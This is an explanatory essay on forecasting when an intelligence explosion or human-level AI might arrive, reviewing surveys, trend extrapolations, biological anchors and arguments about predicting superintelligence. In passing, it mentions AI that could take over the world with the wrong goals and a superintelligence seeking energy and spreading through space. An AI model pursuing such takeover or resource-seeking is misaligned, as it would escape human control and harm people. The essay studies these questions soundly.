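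The position predates the book. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, but warned that anyone with a gut feeling about the date was probably wrong. Muehlhauser developed the point in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), which starts from a 2009 conversation between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI within one to ten decades. Aaronson largely agreed with him about what was possible, and could find no reason in principle why machines could not keep building smarter machines up to the physical limits, but he thought a few thousand years was a more reasonable estimate.

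### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general argument against this kind of forecast in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, but "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If you could describe a future discovery in full, you would already have made it. So nobody can predict history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. Popper did accept predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

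Muehlhauser made a similar argument about AI. He considered growth in computing power fairly predictable, but thought AI probably also needed fundamental mathematical insights. In his MIRI post, he described a lecture from the early 1920s in which the mathematician David Hilbert compared three open problems. Hilbert expected that everyone in the room would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and that nobody would see a proof that √2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental (not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients). He had the order backwards. The third result was proved within a few years, and the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved when Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994.

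Popper's argument rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but not estimating how fast discoveries will come. Language models became roughly three times more efficient each year through algorithms that nobody knew beforehand, yet the overall rate of improvement was steady enough to measure. In a later study for the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser argued that it is probably easier to forecast what technology will be able to do than how it will do it, because economic incentives are tied mostly to the capability.

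In 1989 David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. Of the 43 answers reported in the MIRI post, only one gave the correct year, 1997. Another 13 were too early, 28 were too late, and one was "never". People who extended the trend in the programs' performance were almost exactly right, even though they didn't know what improvements programmers would make.

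How much this argument matters for AI depends on what kind of discovery is still needed. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord contrasts "hill climbing", in which researchers make small changes to current systems and keep whatever works, with rare creative ideas such as connectionism, which builds intelligence from networks of simple units. If hill climbing is enough, trends may continue and forecasters can use them. If full automation needs another idea as important as connectionism, that idea could arrive next month or in thirty years. Nobody knows whether hill climbing is enough. In either case, if AI takes over the search for ideas, the historical rate of discovery will become a worse guide to the future rate.

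### Money, politics and accidents

Muehlhauser's post also lists events that could speed AI up or slow it down. A war or natural disaster could halt research. People might decide that building machines more powerful than themselves is unwise. An advance in neuroscience might reveal how the brain produces intelligence. He imagines a "Sputnik moment", named after the Soviet satellite that started the space race in 1957, in which governments suddenly realise what AI could do and compete to build it.

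The last is closest to what has happened, though companies have led the race. According to Chan and colleagues, leading AI companies are now investing more, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Someone forecasting AI in 2013 from steady research budgets would have missed this, just as Szilard in 1939 could not have known how much the United States would spend on a bomb.

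Spending could also fall. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) describes how different the world might look by 2035. A financial bubble may have burst and bankrupted today's leading AI companies. American export controls may have pushed China into building a better chip industry of its own. China may have invaded Taiwan, the West's biggest source of chips.

Elections and recessions also depend on chance events, yet forecasters give probabilities for them. They can do the same for an intelligence explosion, and can make the forecast conditional on investment continuing to grow. Political uncertainty therefore widens the range of plausible dates without making every date equally plausible.

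A forecast of an intelligence explosion, unlike a forecast of an eclipse, can change the event. A widely believed early date might attract more investment or persuade governments to intervene. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to stop the development of more advanced AI. For them, the date depends partly on a decision that people have yet to make, and they are trying to influence that decision.

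### No earlier case to learn from

Forecasters have no record of earlier machines that automated their own development, so they can't estimate the date the way they would estimate how long a bridge will take to build, by looking up how long similar bridges took. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky writes that if he had seen what happened on a hundred planets in roughly our situation, he would talk about that instead of relying on theory. The lack of earlier cases also means that experts get no feedback on whether they are good at predicting the first human-level AI, whereas astronomers can check their methods against each eclipse.

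Forecasters usually extend a trend instead. Muehlhauser's MIRI post says this requires progress on the chosen measure to be regular enough to extend, and a given score to be a reliable sign that the AI in question has been built. Chess ratings met both requirements for predicting a chess champion, because the measure and the event were practically the same thing. They did not meet the second requirement for predicting anything broader. In 1976 Good wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace of" ultraintelligence, but the programs that reached that strength long ago could only play chess.

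Muehlhauser knew of no measure that met both requirements. The leading candidate is now METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to Chan and colleagues, the time horizon doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. They tentatively extend the faster trend to mid-2028, when AI would complete tasks that take a human expert several months. Many AI research projects take that long.

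The time horizon comes closer to meeting the first requirement than the second. A hundredfold increase takes about 20 months at the faster rate but almost four years at the slower one, so a forecaster has to decide which trend will last. On the second requirement, no one has shown what time horizon, if any, would mean that AI could run a research programme without people, because the hardest parts of the job may not resemble longer versions of the test tasks.

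This argument gives good reason to doubt any single method, but it does not show that the methods contain no information. A trend that has held for several years makes some dates more likely than others, even though it may break.

### Small errors near the threshold

The feedback equation provides a more mathematical reason for doubt. If the growth exponent p is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes 2^−(p−1) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes time T, all the doublings together take

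T / (1 − 2^−(p−1))

This is how long it takes to reach the asymptote. No real process would get there, so the table also gives the time until progress is ten times faster than at the start, which is always 90% of the time to the asymptote. T is 4.5 months, as in Chan and colleagues' example.

| p − 1 | Time to the asymptote | Time until progress is ten times faster | Improvement in software by then |
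|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 19 months | 17 months | about 370-fold |
| 0.10 | 67 months | 60 months | 10 billion-fold |
| 0.05 | 11 years | 10 years | 10²⁰-fold |
| 0 or less | never | never | – |

A small error in p shifts the date far more when p is close to 1. Lowering p − 1 from 0.39 to 0.34 delays the asymptote by a little over two months. Lowering it from 0.10 to 0.05 delays the asymptote by more than five years, and lowering it by another 0.05 removes the asymptote. Errors in T are less serious, because doubling T only doubles all the times.

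The available data cannot distinguish these cases. If β is 1, then p − 1 equals r − 1, so the rows correspond to r values of 1.39, 1.10, 1.05, and 1 or less. Ho and Whitfill's 90% interval for computer vision runs from 0.73 to 2.09, which covers everything from an asymptote after about eight and a half months to no asymptote.

The last column also shows that with p − 1 at 0.05, software would have to become 10²⁰ times better before progress was ten times faster. Forethought's rough estimate of the room for improvement is only about 10¹². If that is right, an exponent slightly above the threshold would be no more explosive in practice than one slightly below it.

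Ord gives a more general formula. If software improves at a speed f(A) when its quality is A, and starts at A₀, the time to the asymptote is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

The integral adds up the time spent at every level of software quality, including levels far beyond any that researchers have observed. When p − 1 is 0.39, 93% of that time has passed once software is a thousand times better, so what happens later hardly affects the date. When p − 1 is 0.05, only 29% has passed by that point, so the date depends mostly on how research would go at levels nobody has observed.

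The form of the equation can matter as much as the numbers in it. If f(A) is A times log A, the curve has no asymptote, but raising log A to the power 1.01 creates one. No realistic set of measurements could distinguish the two curves.

This is the strongest of the arguments if p is close to 1, but weak otherwise. If p − 1 is 0.39 or above, moderate errors change the calculated time by months, which would be precise enough for most purposes. The calculation also counts time from full automation, so a forecaster has to predict that date too, and it depends on the discoveries, the money and the uncertain trends. AI would start speeding up research before then.

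### A range instead of a date

Someone who cannot name a year can still have a useful opinion about timing. Muehlhauser ended his post by saying that it was unreasonable to be 70% confident that AI would come within 30 years, and equally unreasonable to be 70% confident that it would take more than 100. He wrote that this constrained his probabilities "quite a lot", but the constraint is looser than it sounds, because it allows either a 65% chance of AI within 30 years or a 65% chance of AI after 2113. It mainly rules out confident predictions, including the prediction that AI is thousands of years away.

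Several people now publish more definite estimates. Ord collects those in the table in his Forethought essay, where he adds his own.

| Forecaster | Event | Central estimate | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (early 2025) | AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | possibly 2026 or 2027 | almost certainly by 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 (80%) |
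| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as well as a human | 2032 | – |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 3 to 100 years from 2026 (80%) |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | full automation of remote work | 2045 | – |

These dates are for a level of AI, not for an intelligence explosion, which Ord doubts will happen. Clark estimates a chance of at least 60% that a model will have trained its own successor before 2029. That event is closer to the start of the loop, but the estimate doesn't cover whether progress would then accelerate.

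Kokotajlo is well known for expecting advanced AI soon, but his forecast is spread over many years. The most likely year in his distribution is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that the AI he describes will exist by then. He gives 28% to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to all later ones. Ord imagines explaining this to a policymaker, who concludes that the forecaster has no idea when it will happen. Ord admits that this conclusion undersells the forecast, but considers it a much better summary than "four years", which most people would take to mean between three and five.

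Ord argues that everyone should have a similarly broad distribution, for two reasons. Well-informed people disagree, and it would be arrogant to assume that those who disagree with you are almost certainly wrong. Most of them are also very uncertain individually. The second reason is stronger, because some of the disagreement is about definitions. The table contains five different events, and an AI system could do all remote work without being able to take over the world. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists this confusion among common mistakes, along with quoting a central estimate without its error bars.

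Some of the imprecision would remain even with perfect foresight. Ord compares artificial general intelligence to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can usefully plan for the cloud from below, but the mist thickens gradually as they climb, so they can't say at which step they entered it. An article in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that the best AI systems already qualified as artificial general intelligence. Ord sets a higher standard but agrees that the question is debatable.

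A range as wide as Ord's still conflicts with some other forecasts, even though almost nothing that happens in the next few years could refute it. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, whereas Amodei was almost certain of something comparable by 2030, and they cannot both be well calibrated. The estimate can also settle a practical decision, such as whether to write a book. Ord reckons that a book needs about five years to have an effect, from planning to publication and beyond. He once thought there was no longer time to write another, but a one in five chance of being too late is not a good enough reason to give up.

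The arguments that the date cannot be predicted support the claim that nobody can predict it precisely, not that nobody can say anything about it. Most proponents also rely on knowing something about the date, whether or not they say so. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a breakthrough may take another ten years or come tomorrow, and that humanity should react soon. Someone who knew nothing about the date would have no reason to worry more about the next decade than about the decade beginning in 4000. The call to react soon depends on a substantial probability that the date is near, which is itself a vague forecast.

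Ord told Wiblin that he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, or even that it already existed in secret, though he thought both unlikely. He also warns officials against choosing whichever date in the credible range suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts consider that outcome credible too.

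## How dated forecasts have fared

People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. Some of those dates, such as 1978, have passed without it, but forecasts for years such as 2045 can't be checked yet. The best evidence about recent forecasters therefore comes from their predictions on smaller questions, such as whether AI would pass a certain test by a certain year.

### Good and Vinge

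In his 1962 essay, Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978. In 1965 he wrote more cautiously that one was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, which extended his forecast from 16 years ahead to as many as 35. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he still expected one within a few decades. Both 1978 and the end of the century passed without such a machine.

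In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that superhuman intelligence would come within thirty years, or by 2023. He added a window of 2005 to 2030 because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He wrote that if he was wrong, people might see hardware progress level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work. AI chips kept improving, so that warning sign did not appear, but superhuman intelligence has not arrived either, and the window has about four years left.

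### Ninety-five predictions

Two people's dates are too small a sample to judge forecasters in general. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 257 predictions about AI, made from 1950 onward, that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. The dates often differed by fifty years, so many of them must be badly wrong.

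Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about predictions of when AI will arrive. The first is that experts predict AI will come just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of it, so they rejected this theory. The second is that AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away, which is soon enough to make the predictor's work important but too late to prove them wrong during their career. This theory fit the data better. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33.

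Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, based on a mistake, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the pair's spreadsheet had no column for experts. The column they apparently used recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than, for example, a model or a philosophical argument. Five people, including Kurzweil and Good, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong repeated part of the analysis with people sorted by occupation.

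| Group | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though each is small. Armstrong still found a tendency to predict AI in 10 to 25 years in every group except "others". Researchers working on general AI gave the earliest dates, but they may have chosen that work because they expected it to succeed soon, so their dates don't show that they knew more.

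Armstrong and Sotala also found that recent predictions resembled 15 predictions that had already failed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only predictions that named a date before 2012 could have failed by then, so the failed group was unlikely to include long-range predictions.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data, which keeps 65 predictions and leaves out duplicates, survey averages and other unsuitable entries. The six predictions from before 1980 all put AI less than 30 years ahead. Since 30 years was the median for the whole set, this would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Public statements also gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, perhaps because people with surprising views are keener to announce them. So early AI researchers may have been less optimistic as a group than the famous quotations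 suggest. In Donald Michie's 1970s survey, most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

### What AI researchers expect

Surveys reduce this bias by asking people who might never have volunteered a date. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) found that the median expert gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Later surveys questioned people who had published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey that drew replies from 21% of the 1,634 researchers contacted. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a 2019 survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers two more, from 2022 and 2023.

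| Year of survey | Respondents | Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2019 | – | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The 2019 survey asked about almost all economically relevant tasks, while the others asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved one year earlier on average, though researchers already expected most of these much sooner than machines that could do every task.

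The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do all *tasks* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about all *occupations*. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The gap exceeded sixty years in all three surveys that included both questions, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. The questions also differed in that the one about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, while the one about occupations came after others about specific jobs, such as surgeon.

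A subtler change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents gave the probability of AI arriving by certain years, and half gave the years by which that probability would reach certain levels. The first group put a 50% chance of AI doing all tasks 34 years ahead, while the second put it 17 years ahead. Most respondents evidently had no settled date in mind, so a 13-year shift between surveys is better evidence of the direction in which opinion was moving than of where it stood.

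The median researcher also gave a 20% chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after machines could do all tasks, and an 80% chance after thirty years. The median chance of AI vastly better than humans at all professions was 10% after two years and 60% after thirty.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere make new forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports their forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by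 2050 and 75% by 2065.

The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree this century. With that chance included, the probability reaches 50% only in about 2057. These dates are also for when experts will agree that such AI exists, which could be some time after it first exists. Even so, the panel's dates are later than those in the 2023 survey, which is surprising because the panel's definition covers only non-physical work.

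### Metaculus and the superforecasters

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts, including forecasts of when the first general AI will arrive. The table combines readings of that forecast from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

| When people made the forecast | Median year for general AI |
|---|---|
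| 2020 | about 2070 |
| 2021 | 2049 |
| January 2022 | 2055 |
| Later in 2022 | 2037 |
| 2023 | 2033 |
| Early 2025 | 2031 |
| June 2025 | 2033 |
| February 2026 | 2033 |

Forecasters should revise their forecasts in response to news, but if they respond fully, nobody should be able to guess the direction of their next revision. Between 2020 and 2023 the median Metaculus forecast moved almost four decades, mostly toward earlier dates, which suggests that users were too slow to accept how fast AI was improving. Since then it has barely moved, and it rose by two years between early 2025 and early 2026.

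80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, also criticises the question itself. AI has to show general robotic skills, so a system that could do all remote work might not qualify. But AI could meet all four conditions without being able to pursue long projects or have new scientific insights. An accurate forecast of this event could therefore still be a poor forecast of when AI will automate research.

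Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mainly on near-term political and economic events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute invited superforecasters and subject experts to a tournament on risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 169 participants' forecasts on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Language models scored much higher than participants expected on three benchmarks, including one in competition mathematics.

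The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Events with a 2.3% chance happen occasionally, so this miss alone would prove little. Together with the benchmark results, though, it suggests that the superforecasters generally underestimated AI progress.

In the same period, the median superforecaster gave general AI, as Metaculus defines it, a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, another forecasting group with an excellent record, put the chance at about 28% by 2030. Its members had studied AI much more closely, but 80,000 Hours notes that they may have done so because they already thought it important. Neither group has a record on questions that take decades to answer, so their success with short-term questions can't show which is right.

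In a review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) examined surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute. They argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because it appears in independent methods. The methods are only partly independent, though, because everyone using them saw the same language models improve.

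### Biological anchors

Instead of asking people for a date, a forecaster can calculate one. In a 2020 draft report for the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system capable of transforming the world. Her method has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the training would need with the algorithms of 2020.
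2. Estimate how fast better algorithms will reduce this amount.
3. Estimate how fast cheaper chips and bigger budgets will increase the computation that a developer can afford.

Cotra predicted that transformative AI would become affordable when the falling amount of computation needed to train it met the rising amount that developers could buy. The difficult part is estimating the initial requirement, for which Cotra used several "biological anchors". The lowest is the computation that one human brain performs while growing up, around 10²⁴ operations, and the highest is the computation of all animal brains over the whole of evolution, around 10⁴¹. The anchors in between mostly assume a neural network comparable in size to the brain. Cotra weighted the anchors and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

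The two extremes differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. Even if the computation developers could afford grew tenfold every two years, it would take 34 years to get from the lower to the higher. The date therefore depends heavily on the weights, which are a matter of judgement.

Yudkowsky replied in December 2021 with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that there is no reason to expect them to need similar amounts. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict the date of human-level AI from when computers will use 20 watts. He also argued that the computation needed falls as people understand intelligence better, and nobody can predict when those discoveries will come. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who made a similar calculation in 1988 and got a date of about 2010.

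Good also based his 1962 estimate of his machine's cost on the number of neurons in the human cortex. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where participants compared the best computers with the brain. Some thought the computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others thought they might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubled every 18 months, closing the first gap would take 15 years and the second 50. Armstrong and Sotala add that forecasts based on computing power work only if building AI needs no new insights, and that predictors often fail to show this.

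One part of Cotra's forecast can already be checked. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, but the usual estimate for language models between 2012 and 2023 is a halving every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement 16-fold, while halving every eight months cuts it about 33,000-fold. This error made her date too late, and in 2022 she moved her median to about 2040.

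Yudkowsky was therefore right that progress in algorithms was a weak point of the method. But Moravec's date was too early and Cotra's was probably too late, so past forecasts don't show whether a new one made this way would be too early or too late. In the same essay, Yudkowsky admitted that his own behaviour seemed to imply a median date well before 2050. Because he gave no definite figure, nobody can find the faulty assumption in his forecast as they could in Cotra's.

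### Extending the time horizon

A more recent method extends a trend in what AI can do, usually METR's time horizon, without reference to the brain. In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon was about an hour and had been doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, METR reported that it was now doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours.

A forecaster who had extended the older trend from March 2025 would have expected AI to reach about seven hours by November 2026 and 27 hours only in December 2027, about a year too late. The comparison is rough because METR measured the recent figure on new and harder tasks. Still, a one-year error is small compared with the gap of decades between survey answers to two wordings of the same question.

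Experts have made the same mistake more recently. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a stricter version of the time horizon, which requires AI to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time. That horizon stood at 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies one doubling every seven months, the old rate. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert also did not expect AI to reach eight hours until 2030, which would have required the trend to slow to one doubling every 18 to 23 months.

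The trend is harder to extend to the automation of research. If that required AI to do tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours, the trend would get there from 27 hours in autumn 2028 at the current rate and in mid-2030 at the old one. Requiring tasks ten times as long would add only about a year at the current rate, so a moderate error in the threshold would change the date little as long as the trend continues.

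However, there may be no such threshold. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) revises the model of a group that had used time horizons to forecast automated coding, and calls this one of the method's "huge weaknesses". Another is that forecasters disagree about how much the trend will speed up as effective compute grows, and this disagreement can greatly change their dates. The group has started looking at other measures, including how much AI speeds up software engineers.

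### Errors in both directions

The dates in early public predictions were mostly too early, while those in many recent forecasts of AI progress have been too late. In 2022 AI researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs in about 2027, according to 80,000 Hours, which judges that AI could do so by 2024 at the latest. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) describes a survey from August and September 2025 that asked experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. The experts gave this a 20% chance by 2030, according to Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. The Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. Armstrong and Sotala had used it in 2012 as an example of a problem whose solution date was very hard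 to predict.

These recent errors concern particular abilities, so they don't prove that forecasts of superintelligence are also too late. Some recent forecasts have been too early. 80,000 Hours says the leaders of AI companies have been more accurate about recent progress than any other group, but still too optimistic.

Correcting for past errors can make a forecast worse. Grace and colleagues found that later surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that researchers had dated in 2016. In the summer of 2022, someone might reasonably have concluded that AI researchers were usually too optimistic and added a few years to their forecasts, but ChatGPT came out that November. Today someone could make the opposite mistake by assuming that every forecast is too late.

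Forecasters defend explicit dates and probabilities because people can score and correct them. Murphy and colleagues complain that public debates about AI are full of bold claims but rarely produce precise forecasts that could turn out false. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project says it found it useful to record its predictions for 2025 and then compare them with what happened, and it invites the public to do the same. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses 421 people's answers to the 2025 survey.

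| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
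| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Forecasters predicted most of the benchmarks well, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of three. The revenue forecasts were too low because the survey gave an outdated starting figure and because many people expected revenue to double or triple, when it grew about 4.8-fold. Numerical forecasts were needed to separate these causes and to notice that forecasters were better at predicting test scores than effects on the world.

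Numerical forecasts also make it possible to see whether people learn. In 2025 and again in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate AI's expected importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The average rose by 0.39 points among superforecasters, who had underestimated AI progress most in the 2022 tournament, and by 0.20 among experts. Cotra, whose 2020 model had assumed slow progress in algorithms, came third out of the 421 people in the 2025 survey.

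In principle, forecasters' scores could also show whose long-range dates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes plans to find the most accurate panellists and see what else they believe. The 2025 results suggest that this will be difficult. Half of the participants expected that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, but they predicted the year's events about as well as those who expected it later. People with very different dates can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AI to take decades. Benchmark scores can't settle their disagreement, so Epoch AI recommends collecting more data on AI's effects in the real world.

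## What can be predicted without a date

Two people can disagree by decades about when an intelligence explosion will happen and still describe the same event. Many proponents rely on this when they claim that people can foresee some end states, and some of the mechanisms that would lead to them, but not the path or the timing.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky defended this kind of prediction in two blog posts in October 2008, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*. He asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a better player than some ordinary grandmaster. A weak player can't tell the difference from their moves. In any given position, he would predict the same move from either man, the one that he himself thinks is strongest. Believing that Kasparov is better affects only his prediction of the result,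 which is that Kasparov will win. That prediction is vague, because Kasparov could win in an enormous number of ways, but a draw or a loss would count against it.

In Yudkowsky's example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive, even though he can't predict any of the turns and doesn't know where in the city they start. But he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the roads and plans well enough to get there.

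A prediction about how a game will end doesn't have to be built out of predictions about the moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a website about AI safety concepts, shows why. Suppose you assign a probability to each move that the chess computer Deep Blue might make, such as 5% for each of 20 legal moves. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. On every turn, you have the same expectations about both programs' moves, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. You should be pleased if RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, but worried if Deep Blue makes the same move, because it has probably found something you missed.

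The argument is sound, but it works best when the gap in ability is large. On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect 64% of the available game points. A lead of 400 points raises this to 91%, and a lead of 800 points to 99%. If AI stopped improving when it was only slightly better than people, the result of a contest between them would be much harder to predict than if it became far better.

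You also need to know what the stronger side wants. Kasparov wants to win, but nobody knows what goals a superintelligence would have. Arbital offers a partial answer with the example of a giant alien machine. An engineer who found superconducting cables inside it could infer that they carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Energy is useful for many purposes, so it may be easier to predict that a superintelligence would seek energy than to predict how it would use it.

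Chess is also a closed world. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but can be sure it won't reach out and upset the board. A superintelligence acting in the wider world would have many more options, and the result could be much more complicated than a win, a draw or a loss.

A larger limitation is that the chess example starts with a player who already exists and has a long record of winning. It therefore supports predictions about what a superintelligence could do once someone had built it, but provides no evidence that a feedback loop would produce one.

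### Vinge's wall

Vinge's "opaque wall across the future" seems to contradict all this. The idea came partly from his work as a novelist. He wanted to write about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the event-horizon argument into a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, the proof goes, that person would be just as intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

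The proof covers only exact and consistent predictions of particular actions. Even these are possible in simple settings, since an ordinary adult can play noughts and crosses as well as any machine. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, accepts that people can do better than chance and can usually predict the overall behaviour of an intelligent system without knowing the steps in between. His result is compatible with the chess example.

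Whether Vinge's view is compatible with Yudkowsky's depends on which version Vinge meant. In a 1998 reply to critics, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that it would lead to progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This mild version is compatible with Yudkowsky's view, because people can understand less about the future and still predict some of it.

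The strong version, that the world beyond the wall is unknowable, does conflict with it. The economist Robin Hanson objected that a creature with human-level thought could understand higher levels of thought at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he had come to find Hanson's view more plausible. He could imagine a superhuman with extraordinarily good intuition but a conscious mind no deeper than a person's.

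Vinge expected the transition to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. In another reply, *Singularity*, he wrote that his claim left the form of the post-human world completely open, but that he liked to speculate about it. For planning, he considered three cases: no singularity, a hard (abrupt) takeoff and a soft (gradual) one.

Yampolskiy quotes two other critics of the strong version. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested starting with what the laws of physics rule out. Nielsen's approach is less likely to be wrong but also less informative, since the laws of physics allow a huge range of futures. Bostrom's forecast is more specific, but it assumes that more space and matter would help the superintelligence achieve its goals.

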